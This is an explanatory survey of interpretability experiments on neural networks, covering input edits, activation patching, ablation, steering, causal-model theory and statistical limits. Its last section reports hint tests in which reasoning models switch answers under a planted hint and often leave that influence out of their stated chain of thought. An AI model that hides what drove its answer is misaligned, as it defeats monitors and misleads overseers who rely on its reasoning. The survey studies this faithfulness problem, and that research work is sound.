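# Input Edits and Internal Interventions as Evidence About How Neural Networks Work

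## Two ways to experiment on a network whose every part is visible

A neural network is a computer program that uses a long series of arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a probability for every word that might come next. Programmers choose the form of those steps, and a training procedure sets the numbers used in them, called weights, by adjusting them over many examples. Because nobody picks the weights by hand, nobody starts out knowing how a trained network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out.

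Researchers run two kinds of experiments on neural networks. In an input edit, they change the text, image or other input, run the network unmodified, and compare the outputs. In an internal intervention, they overwrite some of the intermediate numbers partway through a run, and the network computes the rest from the altered values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers do not have such ready access to the internal states of a biological brain.

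### The network as a causal model

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input and Y is the output. H₁ and H₂ are lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Each function stands for one layer, which multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights, adds constants, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function.

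Language models follow the same plan, but they cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a separate list of activations for each token at each layer. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers and 512 numbers per list. Only components called attention heads move information between tokens' lists, copying it from earlier tokens to later ones. So if the model is to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are", one or more attention heads must copy the information that "keys" is plural toward the end of the phrase, where the model computes the probabilities for the next word.

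All this makes a network an unusually clean example of what statisticians call a causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that fixes the variable's value given the values of the others. In a network, the variables are the input, the activations and the output, and the trained weights supply the mechanisms. A heading in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reads "the compute graph is the causal graph". The code shows which variables directly affect which others, and only the input comes from outside, whereas an epidemiologist has to guess at these links and allow for causes that no one measured.

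Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, cautions that treating a network as a causal model defines what it means to intervene on its computation but makes no claim about causes in the world. For example, a network that predicts disease from X-rays is a complete causal model of its own predictions, though it may be a poor model of the disease.

### Repeating a run

The equations give only one result for a given input and set of weights, so a second run should repeat the first exactly. Chatbots can still answer the same question differently, mainly because the network outputs probabilities and separate software then draws the next token at random. Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes the draws repeat. Many interpretability experiments skip the draw and record the probabilities themselves.

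A smaller source of variation remains in the hardware. Computers round the results of their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes sampling repeatable, but exact numerical repeatability also requires low-level routines that always add in the same order, whatever other requests the server processes in the same batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of models that always took the most probable token, on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy still varied between set-ups when the models computed in a common 16-bit number format, but hardly at all in 32-bit. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), routines from Thinking Machines Lab whose results don't depend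 on batch size produced bit-identical outputs over 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, though they ran more slowly.

### Four operations on one sentence pair

The phrase x is "The key near the cabinet", and its partner x′ is "The keys near the cabinet". The grammatical next word is "is" for x and "are" for x′. The symbol f denotes the whole network.

An **input edit** feeds in x′ and gives

y = f(x′),

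which the experimenter compares with f(x). Good edits change one thing at a time. The sentences also have to tell rival explanations apart. In the agreement items that *CausalGym* (2024) builds on, a distractor noun, in the position of "cabinet" here, has the opposite number to the subject, so a network that follows whichever noun came last will prefer the wrong verb.

For an internal intervention, cut the chain at some layer. Let e be everything up to the cut and g everything after it, so that h = e(x) is the full set of activations at that layer and f(x) = g(h). The experimenter substitutes other values h′ and lets the rest run:

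y = g(h′).

The remaining operations differ in where h′ comes from.

**Activation patching** takes the replacement values from another run. The experimenter first runs the network on x′ and stores the activations (the source run), then runs it on x and overwrites the activations at a chosen place with the stored values (the base run). Researchers copy only some of the activations, such as the whole list at the token "keys" or the output of one attention head at the last token. If they copied every activation in the layer, for every token, g would receive e(x′) and return f(x′), the same answer as the input edit. The result of a partial copy, h′, mixes activations from the singular and plural sentences, and it may be a state that no single input produces.

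In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on models from five families in 29 languages. They gave the models prompts that required a verb form to match a pronoun, and patched one attention head at a time from a run with one pronoun into a run with another. In languages whose verbs change with the subject, the heads that mattered overlapped substantially.

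The effect of a patch can depend on which sentence is the base and which is the source. Solinsky and Pakhomov patched single components of the activations that mark plural nouns, in phrases like "The man that the dog sees". In Gemma-2-2B, giving the most important component its singular value in a plural sentence moved the verb preference 56% of the way to that of the singular sentence, while the reverse patch moved it only 26% of the way to that of the plural sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reverse patch had the larger effect, 69% compared with 46%.

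**Ablation** aims to remove a contribution rather than swap it for another. The experimenter replaces an activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. In the example, the experimenter might zero the output of a single attention head at "cabinet" and check whether the preference for "is" over "are" weakens.

**Steering** adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a number α of the experimenter's choosing:

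h′ = h + αv.

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes an attention head whose output encodes the subject's number along a single direction, which later neurons use to make the matching verb forms more likely. This direction is a natural candidate for v when the property of interest is grammatical number. Adding enough of it, pointed toward the plural, to the singular sentence's activations should push the output toward "are". The definition does not limit α to the range that occurs in ordinary runs.

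Researchers use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that "activation patching" can also cover zeroing, added noise and steering. They use values from another input in their own evaluations, and cite the argument that each component then receives only a value it would actually take.

### Putting a number on the effect

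Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, supplied measures for both kinds of experiment, using the language model GPT-2. They start from the ratio between the probabilities of the wrong and the right verb form for the original sentence. Then they swap the subject's number, keep the same two verb forms in the same places, and compute the ratio again. The total effect is the relative change:

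total effect = (ratio after the swap ÷ ratio before it) − 1.

Suppose a network makes "is" 50 times as probable as "are" after "The key near the cabinet", and "are" 40 times as probable as "is" after "The keys near the cabinet". The ratio of "are" to "is" rises from 1/50 to 40, and the total effect is 1,999. In sentences where the verb directly follows its subject, Finlayson and colleagues found average total effects between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. An earlier study of gender bias reported values below 250 on the same kind of measure. More generally, the total effect is the change in output from replacing the whole input with another.

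To find out how much of this passes through a particular neuron, they left the sentence alone and set that neuron to the value it would have had under the swap. The relative change in the ratio is then the neuron's indirect effect. Later studies often work with a difference of log-probabilities (or of the raw scores behind them) and report a recovery fraction:

recovery = (s_patched − s_base) ÷ (s_source − s_base),

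where s is the score in favour of the source run's answer. In the invented example, the natural logarithm of the "are"-to-"is" ratio is about −3.9 in the base run and 3.7 in the source run. A patch that brings it to −0.1 has recovered half the gap. The denominator here is the total effect on a log scale, so even a study of internal parts depends on an input edit for its yardstick.

The result also depends on the choice of edit. Mueller and colleagues stress that the second input largely defines the task under study. If the source sentence had been "The dogs near the cabinet", a patch at the noun would carry over information about animals as well as plurality, so a change in the verb's probability would be harder to interpret.

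These figures have statistical uncertainty even though there is no noise inside the network, because researchers test a finite sample of sentences and want to draw conclusions about the rest. Asiaee applies a standard bound for scores between 0 and 1, which requires 738 independent tests to estimate an average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the spread of the scores.

### Why experiment on something that can be read

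Experiments are still useful when researchers can inspect every weight and activation. Geiger and colleagues grant that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know "all the low-level causal facts". A list of every multiplication and addition in the run is a complete and correct answer to why the network gave "are" a high probability, but no one can learn anything from it.

Even a small network can be hard to understand from its weights. Geiger and colleagues discuss one with just 24 neurons between input and output. It takes four shapes, and the right answer is True when the first two match and the last two match, or when neither pair matches. With three kinds of shape, there are only 81 possible inputs. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. One can set the weights by hand so that the network implements this algorithm, but when the weights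 come from training, looking at them gives no clue whether it does. Experiments can settle the question, in this case using distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in the activations to patch.

Researchers therefore want a short description that is true of the long one. For subject-verb agreement, it might be that the network marks the subject noun as singular or plural, an attention head copies the mark to the last token, and the copied mark makes the matching verb forms more likely. Such a description predicts the effects of interventions, so experiments can show that it is wrong. Solinsky and Pakhomov began with almost exactly this description for singular nouns, but in three of their four sets of sentences they found no component that marks singular nouns. The model mostly marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, which would be hard to guess from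 seeing it conjugate verbs correctly.

### Dependence, carriage and control

It is easy to run together three questions that one might ask about the verb.

Input edits directly test what the output depends on. Changing the subject's number changes the verb the model prefers, and changing the number of a noun between the subject and the verb shows whether that noun also has an effect. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium preferred the correct verb more strongly when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject, so the output depends somewhat on a noun that is grammatically irrelevant to the verb's form.

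*Which parts carry that dependence on ordinary inputs?* This question is about the natural mechanism, the computation that runs when nobody interferes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a clear answer for a two-layer network trained on template sentences. Blocking one attention link, from the subject to the position of the verb, dropped accuracy to about 50% in three training runs. Finding the information somewhere inside a network is not enough to answer the question. Solinsky and Pakhomov report, for example, that in Pythia-70M more components mark plural nouns than affect the verb.

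To find out what *could* control the output, an experimenter can use any change that works, even one the network never makes on its own. Solinsky and Pakhomov discovered by accident that such a change may not show what the network normally uses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each list of activations as a short list of active "features" drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Feature 961 in the fifth layer seemed to make the model choose plural verbs. Setting it by hand at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees" strongly and consistently raised the probability of plural verbs. But in runs without intervention, its value depended on whether "dog", the noun inside the clause, was singular or plural, and not on "man", with which the next verb has to agree. The model was not using the feature for this kind of agreement. They afterwards required a candidate feature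 to have an effect when set and also to take clearly separate ranges of values on singular and plural sentences in normal operation.

Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that correctly identifying a mechanism and testing it causally may still not give reliable control over the behaviour. One reason they list is the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network make up for a component that an experimenter has knocked out.

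## What each kind of experiment can establish in principle

A network small enough to check by hand makes the limits of both methods easy to see.

### Four networks with identical activations

Let the input x be 0 or 1, and let two hidden units, a and b, both copy it. We can build four networks this way that differ only in their output unit. One outputs a, one outputs b, one outputs "a or b" (1 if at least one of them is 1), and one outputs "a and b" (1 only if both are 1).

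The networks have only two possible inputs, so an experimenter can try every input edit. When x = 0, all four networks have a = b = 0 and output 0. When x = 1, they all have a = b = 1 and output 1. Recording the hidden units as well as the output doesn't help tell the networks apart, because those recordings match too.

Now take x = 0 as the base run and x = 1 as the source run, and patch one hidden unit at a time:

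| State (a, b) | How to produce it | Outputs a | Outputs b | Outputs "a or b" | Outputs "a and b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | input x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | input x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | patch a only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | patch b only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two patches give a different pair of results for each network: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Four outputs, one per state, define a function of two binary units. Ordinary inputs supply two of those outputs, and the four networks are the only ways to fill in the other two. The patches supply those two, so they complete the account of how the output depends on a and b.

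The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are informative because no input produces them. If two variables match on every input, experiments confined to reachable states cannot show which of them the output depends on, so the experimenter has to make them differ. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a general theorem that, for almost all causal models, observing the undisturbed system does not determine what interventions would do.

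Sometimes recording a network's interior is enough to identify it, without any intervention. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two noisy networks of four binary units, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain. For any input, the two have the same output probabilities at the moment they respond, so no number of input-output trials can tell them apart. But recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. The four networks above are a harder case because their interiors also match.

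### When to leave the reachable states

It is hard to know whether two variables in a language model *always* move together or do so only in the sentences the experimenter tried. If every test sentence has either two singular nouns or two plural ones, the experimenter can't separate the number of "key" from the number of "cabinet", but adding an ordinary input such as "The key near the cabinets" separates them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a similar example for methods that learn concepts from a model's activations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, such a method recovers some blend of the two. It makes sense to look for a separating input first and to patch if there isn't one.

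The reason for this order is that a patch can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. Suppose the network that outputs b has a third unit, c, which is 1 only when a and b differ, and that the output is the opposite of b whenever c is 1. On both inputs c is 0, and the output copies b. Patching either a or b alone switches c on, so the output is 1 when a is patched and 0 when b is patched. These are the results (1, 0), the same as for the network that outputs a. In the terms of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), c is a hidden pathway, meaning that it is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. An experimenter who records c during the patched runs will at least notice that it takes a value it never takes on natural inputs.

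### Why not read the weights?

For the original four networks, anyone could skip the experiments and look at the output unit. Suppose it computes

output = 1 if w₁a + w₂b > t, and 0 otherwise.

With weights of 1 and 0 and a threshold t of 0.5, the network outputs a. Swapping the weights makes it output b. If both weights are 1, the network outputs "a or b" at a threshold of 0.5 and "a and b" at a threshold of 1.5.

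This works because there are so few combinations to think through. If n hidden units all copy x, ordinary inputs still reach only two of the 2ⁿ possible states, and the number of functions that fit both is

2^(2ⁿ − 2).

That is four functions for two units, 64 for three and more than a billion for five. The weights determine which of these functions is the right one, but learning how it treats a particular combination of units requires working through the arithmetic for that combination, and each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. He and colleagues checked every combination for part of GPT-2 small, by patching rather than by reading weights. They chose the 14 attention heads with the most influence on one task and computed the effect of patching each of their 16,384 subsets over 2,048 pairs of prompts. The model's full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

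Nor do the weights say which states ordinary inputs produce. Finding that out takes runs on actual inputs.

### Patching a whole layer

If the experimenter patches a and b at the same time, the state becomes (1, 1) and all four networks output 1, so the experiment only repeats the run on x = 1.

The same thing happens in large models. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, define a complete cut as a set of activations of one of two kinds. It may be every token position of one layer, provided that later layers read nothing from before that layer and that the two inputs have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding. Or it may be the last layer's activations at the last token, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next word. They prove that whole-state patching at a complete cut changes the output by exactly the total effect:

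G = T,

where G is the effect of the patch and T is the total effect. The conditions on length, alignment and padding ensure that everything else the later layers use, such as the position numbers, is the same in both runs.

Such a patch gives no evidence about the network beyond what the input edit already gives, but it does provide a fixed reference for comparison. If some other intervention at a complete cut moves the output further than T, as learned directions often do, copying the source run's activations cannot produce the extra effect.

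A patch is therefore informative only when it is incomplete. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a movie review in the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the base and source differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word's position alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the activations for the other word still came from the base run. The effect of an incomplete patch can also exceed T, though this happened in only one of the seven models they tested on a sentiment task. In that model, Pythia-410m, patching both words' positions at layers 14 and 15 produced 120.3% and 121.7% of the total effect.

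A patch that replaces only some of a network's activations can still leave the network in a state that some input could produce. For example, before the first layer, tokens have not yet exchanged information, so patching the activations at one position is the same as replacing the token there in the text.

### Combinations that single patches miss

Most studies patch one component at a time, which also limits what they can establish. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) state the general rule behind the four-network example. An experiment can tell two proposed mechanisms apart exactly when they predict different outputs in at least one state that the experiment reaches. Researchers can apply this rule before they look at any output, using only the recorded activations.

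Consider a component A that feeds a later component B. Summarise their activations by one number each, a and b, and suppose that B responds linearly, so b = ma + c for some constants m and c. Patching A lets B recompute, which keeps the state on that line. Patching B leaves a at its original value a₀. Now take any formula for the output and add a multiple of

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

The left factor is zero when the experimenter patches only B, and the right factor is zero when the experimenter patches only A. The old and new formulas therefore give the same result for any patch to one component, but they can give completely different results when both components change at once.

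Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single patches leave undetermined. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single patches fix only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30.0% undetermined. With five variables, single patches fix 16 out of 56 and leave 71.4% undetermined.

Those percentages assume linear connections, but transformers also contain nonlinear steps. Single patches miss only terms of degree five or higher when their effects pass through an idealised version of the normalisation step, and they miss no polynomial terms through a softmax, the function that attention heads use to weigh tokens. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches could always distinguish cubic formulas in principle, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of an interaction like the one above was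 more than ten times as large in states with both components patched as in states with only one patched.

The remedy is to run the missing combinations. Let Y(u, v) be the output score when the experimenter sets A to u and B to v, and let u₀ and v₀ be their values in the base run. Then compute

Y(u, v) − Y(u, v₀) − Y(u₀, v) + Y(u₀, v₀).

The result is zero if the two components' contributions add. For the hidden units of the four networks, it is 0 for the network that outputs a and the network that outputs b, 1 for the network that outputs "a and b", and −1 for the network that outputs "a or b".

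Kadu and colleagues ran this test in GPT-2 small on prompts that name two people, say Mary and John, then name John again as the giver of a drink, and stop just before the recipient. The model should supply "Mary". Earlier work had found that some heads copy a name to the output and that others, in earlier layers, make them attend less to the repeated name. When the experimenters set the name-copying head's output, changing an earlier head altered the effect of that output by only 2.62% of its usual size in the median run, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. So for these heads, the effect measured with a single patch holds fairly well when an earlier head is also changed. Because the experimenters set the name-copying head's output themselves, the test cannot show whether the earlier head would have changed it.

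### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association (what tends to occur with what), intervention (what happens if someone changes something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case had something been different). Evidence from a lower rung is generally not enough to answer a question on a higher one.

Yang and Bareinboim's *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* gives a model that illustrates the gap between intervention and counterfactual. People follow one of two diets, and an outcome such as high cholesterol is either present or absent. The choice of diet makes a difference to everyone, because the first diet causes high cholesterol in 70% of people and prevents it in the other 30%. A randomised trial would find high cholesterol in 70% of people on the first diet and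 30% on the second, which could easily be taken to mean that the choice makes a difference to only about 40% of people. No randomised trial can reveal that it makes a difference to everyone, since nobody can be on both diets at once.

Joshi and colleagues classify activation patching and ablation as interventions. In their view, such experiments show how changing the activations affects behaviour, usually on average over a set of prompts. Many papers go further and describe a component as *the* mechanism, or suggest that the model would not have produced its answer without it. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 papers, using language models for most of the annotation, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports.

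Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its layer-5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such a counterfactual question has three steps: infer the outside factors behind the observed case, make the change, and compute the result with those factors held fixed. They argue that ordinary patching only makes the change, because the other two steps need a structural causal model.

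But a neural network is such a model. Yang and Bareinboim note that when the equations are fully known, every rung can be computed directly. They consider this rare in real-world problems, and the equations are indeed not fully known for diets. For a neural network, the outside factors are the input and, if software draws the next token at random, the seed. The experimenter has both, and so can run the same prompt with and without the change, which the dieter cannot do.

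The Eiffel Tower question is especially easy to answer. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, the layer-5 activations include the activations of the entire layer. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, they form a complete cut, so the answer is whatever the model outputs for the Colosseum prompt.

The same objection applies to their account of necessity. They define a set of components as necessary for an answer if setting those components to zero on that input would have changed the output, which one rerun can determine. They are right that someone has to specify what stays fixed, since later components can either recompute or be held at their original values. The experimenter must also choose between zero and other replacement values. Each combination of these choices defines a different counterfactual question, but each has a definite answer.

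*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) identifies patching with the natural indirect effect, which Pearl defined with counterfactuals. It measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In medicine, this can involve the outcome a patient would have without the treatment but with the blood pressure that the treatment would have produced in that patient. Doctors cannot observe one patient both with and without the treatment at the same time, but researchers studying a network can take the intermediate variable's value from the source run and everything else from the base run.

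Some of the disagreement is about what "counterfactual" means. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses the word for any run of an algorithm in which someone has fixed an internal value. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes "coherent counterfactual ablations", which change the input and then run the unmodified network on it. Patching *a* alone in the four networks would be a counterfactual only in the first, looser sense, since no input produces the resulting state.

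Joshi and colleagues' point about averages still applies here. Suppose that ablating a head on 100 prompts turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. Accuracy doesn't change, though the head affected 60 answers. Someone who reads only the accuracy figure is in the same position as the people running the diet trial. The researchers can easily fix this by publishing the result for each prompt, which they already have.

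Their objection has the most force when a claim is about human concepts. An example is the question "Would the model have refused this request if it had not represented it as harmful?" The network's equations contain no variable named "harmful", so someone has to decide which activations stand for harmfulness, and what values they would have if the request were harmless but otherwise the same. If harmful requests in the data were also mostly rude, the chosen activations may stand for rudeness, or for both. Rerunning the network with those activations changed gives the exact effect of the change, but does not show what the activations stand for.

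Similarly, the word "the" in "the mechanism" implies that no other components would have produced the same result. A rerun that changes one set of components does not rule out a backup, which is one way that ablation misses redundant causes. So there is little dispute left about the activations in a recorded run. The remaining disagreements are about the names researchers give to activations, the alternatives they have excluded, and the inputs they have not tried.

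Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found that papers rarely state the assumptions that would fill these gaps. None of the 10 papers in their first audit or the 30 in their second had a section on the assumptions needed to get from the evidence to the causal claim. They ask authors to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

### Where uncertainty enters

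Since the network adds no noise of its own, the uncertainty comes from sampling. Researchers sample interventions as well as inputs, and Asiaee writes the quantity they estimate as an average,

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input drawn from one distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another, and Y is the score for that run.

Changing either distribution changes the claim. In one of Asiaee's examples, a test compares a network with a simplified version of it by replacing some internal values in both with values from another run. The test measures whether the simplified version stays accurate under mild disturbance if each value has a 10% chance of being replaced, and under severe disturbance if the chance is 50%. The two scores may differ without either being wrong, so a score means little without the rule for choosing interventions.

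The usual error bars are also valid only if the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good needs wider error bars. Asiaee gives a simple formula for intervals that remain valid however often one looks. After 738 tests, its margin is about 0.11, compared with 0.05 under the standard bound. In Asiaee's experiments, a more refined version that accounts for how much the scores vary cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

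Searching through many candidates adds another risk. He et al. studied claims that some small set of heads carries the information a task needs. The test was whether patching the set succeeds on more than a given share of prompts. With thousands of candidate sets and only 100 prompts, a few sets will score above their true success rate by chance. When such a claim was false by a small margin, taking the scores at face value led to accepting it 38% of the time.

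They also prove a minimum for the average number of trials:

trials ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ D*.

Here α is the error rate the researcher will accept, and D* measures how much each trial helps distinguish the actual mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. For the claim that one of the four networks outputs a, input edits have a D* of zero, so no amount of data will be enough.

A claim about a type of model, rather than one set of weights, also depends on a sample of trained networks. A study by He and colleagues examined ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, the answer to a task passed through a single attention head, while in another the smallest sufficient set contained five heads, with accuracies of 99% and 97% respectively. Testing more prompts on one of these networks would not reveal how the others work.

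Finally, rounding errors can obscure very small effects. Kadu and colleagues repeated their name-completion experiment on 24 new prompts, then reran every test in reverse order with a different batch size to measure how much the results varied for purely numerical reasons. For the heads from the published explanation, the interaction was more than ten times this variation in all 281 runs they kept. For comparison heads with no known role in the task, it exceeded ten times the variation in only 111 of 268 runs. The interaction between the published heads was again small on the new prompts, but the researchers could not establish whether it was larger than the interaction between the comparison heads.

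## Evidence from editing inputs

In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, often misread a function in a 50-line animation script. The function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds its second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. Renaming the parameters a and b, without changing the arithmetic, reduced the error to 1 response in 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also led to the error, while multiplier and offset did not.

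Input edits like this one have the advantage of leaving the network unchanged. Every internal state in the experiment is therefore one that an input produces, and the result concerns a mistake that a programmer could run into. Outsiders can also run such experiments on models whose weights are secret.

Karvonen and colleagues automated the process. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A language model flags unexpected behaviour, an agent tries 5 to 15 edits to find out what causes it, and a separate judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. They use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that further edits can test, not an account of the network's internal computation.

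### Writing the second text

The simplest design is a minimal pair, two texts that differ in a single property. Changing one property can still mean changing several words. In Spanish, "the talented programmer" is "el programador talentoso" for a man and "la programadora talentosa" for a woman, so the article and the adjective have to change along with the noun. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) wrote an algorithm that follows the grammatical links in a sentence and changes every word that must agree with the edited noun. This let them use real sentences rather than templates with a slot for the noun. The effects they estimated from templates bore little resemblance to those from real sentences.

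Changing the service from bad to good in a restaurant review requires a person or a language model to rewrite the text. People did this for CEBaB, a benchmark of edited reviews. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) instead used ChatGPT, instructing it to change one concept and keep certain others fixed. For example, a good edit of "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" makes the waiter friendly and keeps the praise for the lobster and decor.

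They then compared the effects estimated from machine-written edits with those from human-written ones, for 24 changes of concept and five sentiment models. The average error was 0.30 for ChatGPT with three examples in its prompt, and 0.28 for a small model trained on human edits. Pairing each review with a random real review that had the desired property gave an error of 0.66, and the best method of choosing the real review lowered this to 0.52. Model-written edits are therefore a decent substitute for human ones, at least for short reviews.

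The editor also has to decide what should change along with the concept. Suppose someone removes a degree from a CV. Keeping the candidate's later jobs isolates the direct effect of the degree, while also changing the jobs that required it measures the degree and its consequences together. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) make this choice explicit with equations for how the concepts behind a text influence one another. A language model turns the resulting values into a CV or another document. For the counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it, and generate the text again with the same random inputs. The resulting counterfactual is exact, but only in an artificial world whose equations the researchers chose.

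### Individual and average effects

Let x be a text in which a concept has the value c, let x′ be its edited version with the value c′, and let f be the model's output score. The individual effect of the concept is

individual effect = f(x′) − f(x),

and the average effect is the mean of this difference over many texts. Take an invented sentiment model that scores reviews from 0 to 1, and change the service from bad to good:

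| Rest of the review | Score with bad service | Score with good service | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food, fair price | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Superb food | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Food poisoning | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average food, noisy room | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.60** | **0.20** |

The average effect of service is 0.20, but the effect is large for one review and close to zero for two others. If the model's answers vary from run to run, f can be the rate of some behaviour. For example, renaming the parameters of randomNum reduced the error rate from 26/30 to 1/30, an effect of about −0.83.

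Comparing real reviews that praise the service with real reviews that complain about it requires no editing, but it can overstate the effect of service on the score, because restaurants with good service also tend to have good food. If the reviews with praise score 0.85 on average, the difference from 0.40 is 0.45, more than twice the actual effect. Gat and colleagues prove that a method that uses only observed texts can even rank two concepts in the wrong order if something unobserved influences both the concepts and the rest of the text.

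Amini and colleagues compared the language model BERT's activations in two ways, first between the two sentences of each edited pair and then simply between masculine and feminine sentences. The estimates from edited pairs agreed closely across two collections of Spanish text, while those from the simple comparison were less stable. They also used edited pairs to test which adjectives the model RoBERTa predicts for a noun. Making the noun feminine raised the probability of "beautiful", and making it masculine raised the probability of "rational".

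### Hints and stated reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers would like to monitor this text for signs of trouble, but that works only if the model includes what influenced its answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint toward a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether it mentions the professor in its reasoning.

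In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied by type of hint. When the hint was a user's opinion, models acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases.

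These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress it in their answers. The gap alone is weak evidence of suppression, though, because an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves most of it out.

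Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself because a chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few sentences, so it may omit the hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. In their own hint tests on three small models, the reasoning behind at least 80% of the switched answers didn't mention the hint. When they replaced this reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had some effect on the answers even though it left out the hint. They also report from a mediation analysis that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions it.

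Their other argument is less convincing. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this chance was close to 0.9 at k = 16. But a model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its responses would reach

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

This shows that the model can mention the hint, but a monitor has only the one response that the model gave. Extra samples made little difference when the hints were in metadata or visual markings.

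The final answer is also a crude measure of influence, since a hint can change the argument without changing the conclusion. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, look for such changes by holding the response fixed. They take a prompt x and a version x′ with a suggestion added, and append the same written response y to both. At each position t in the response, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token:

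p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) and p(· | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The response is identical in both runs, so any difference comes from the suggestion. Two freely generated responses would be much harder to compare, because their wording can differ from the first sentence even when the prompt stays the same.

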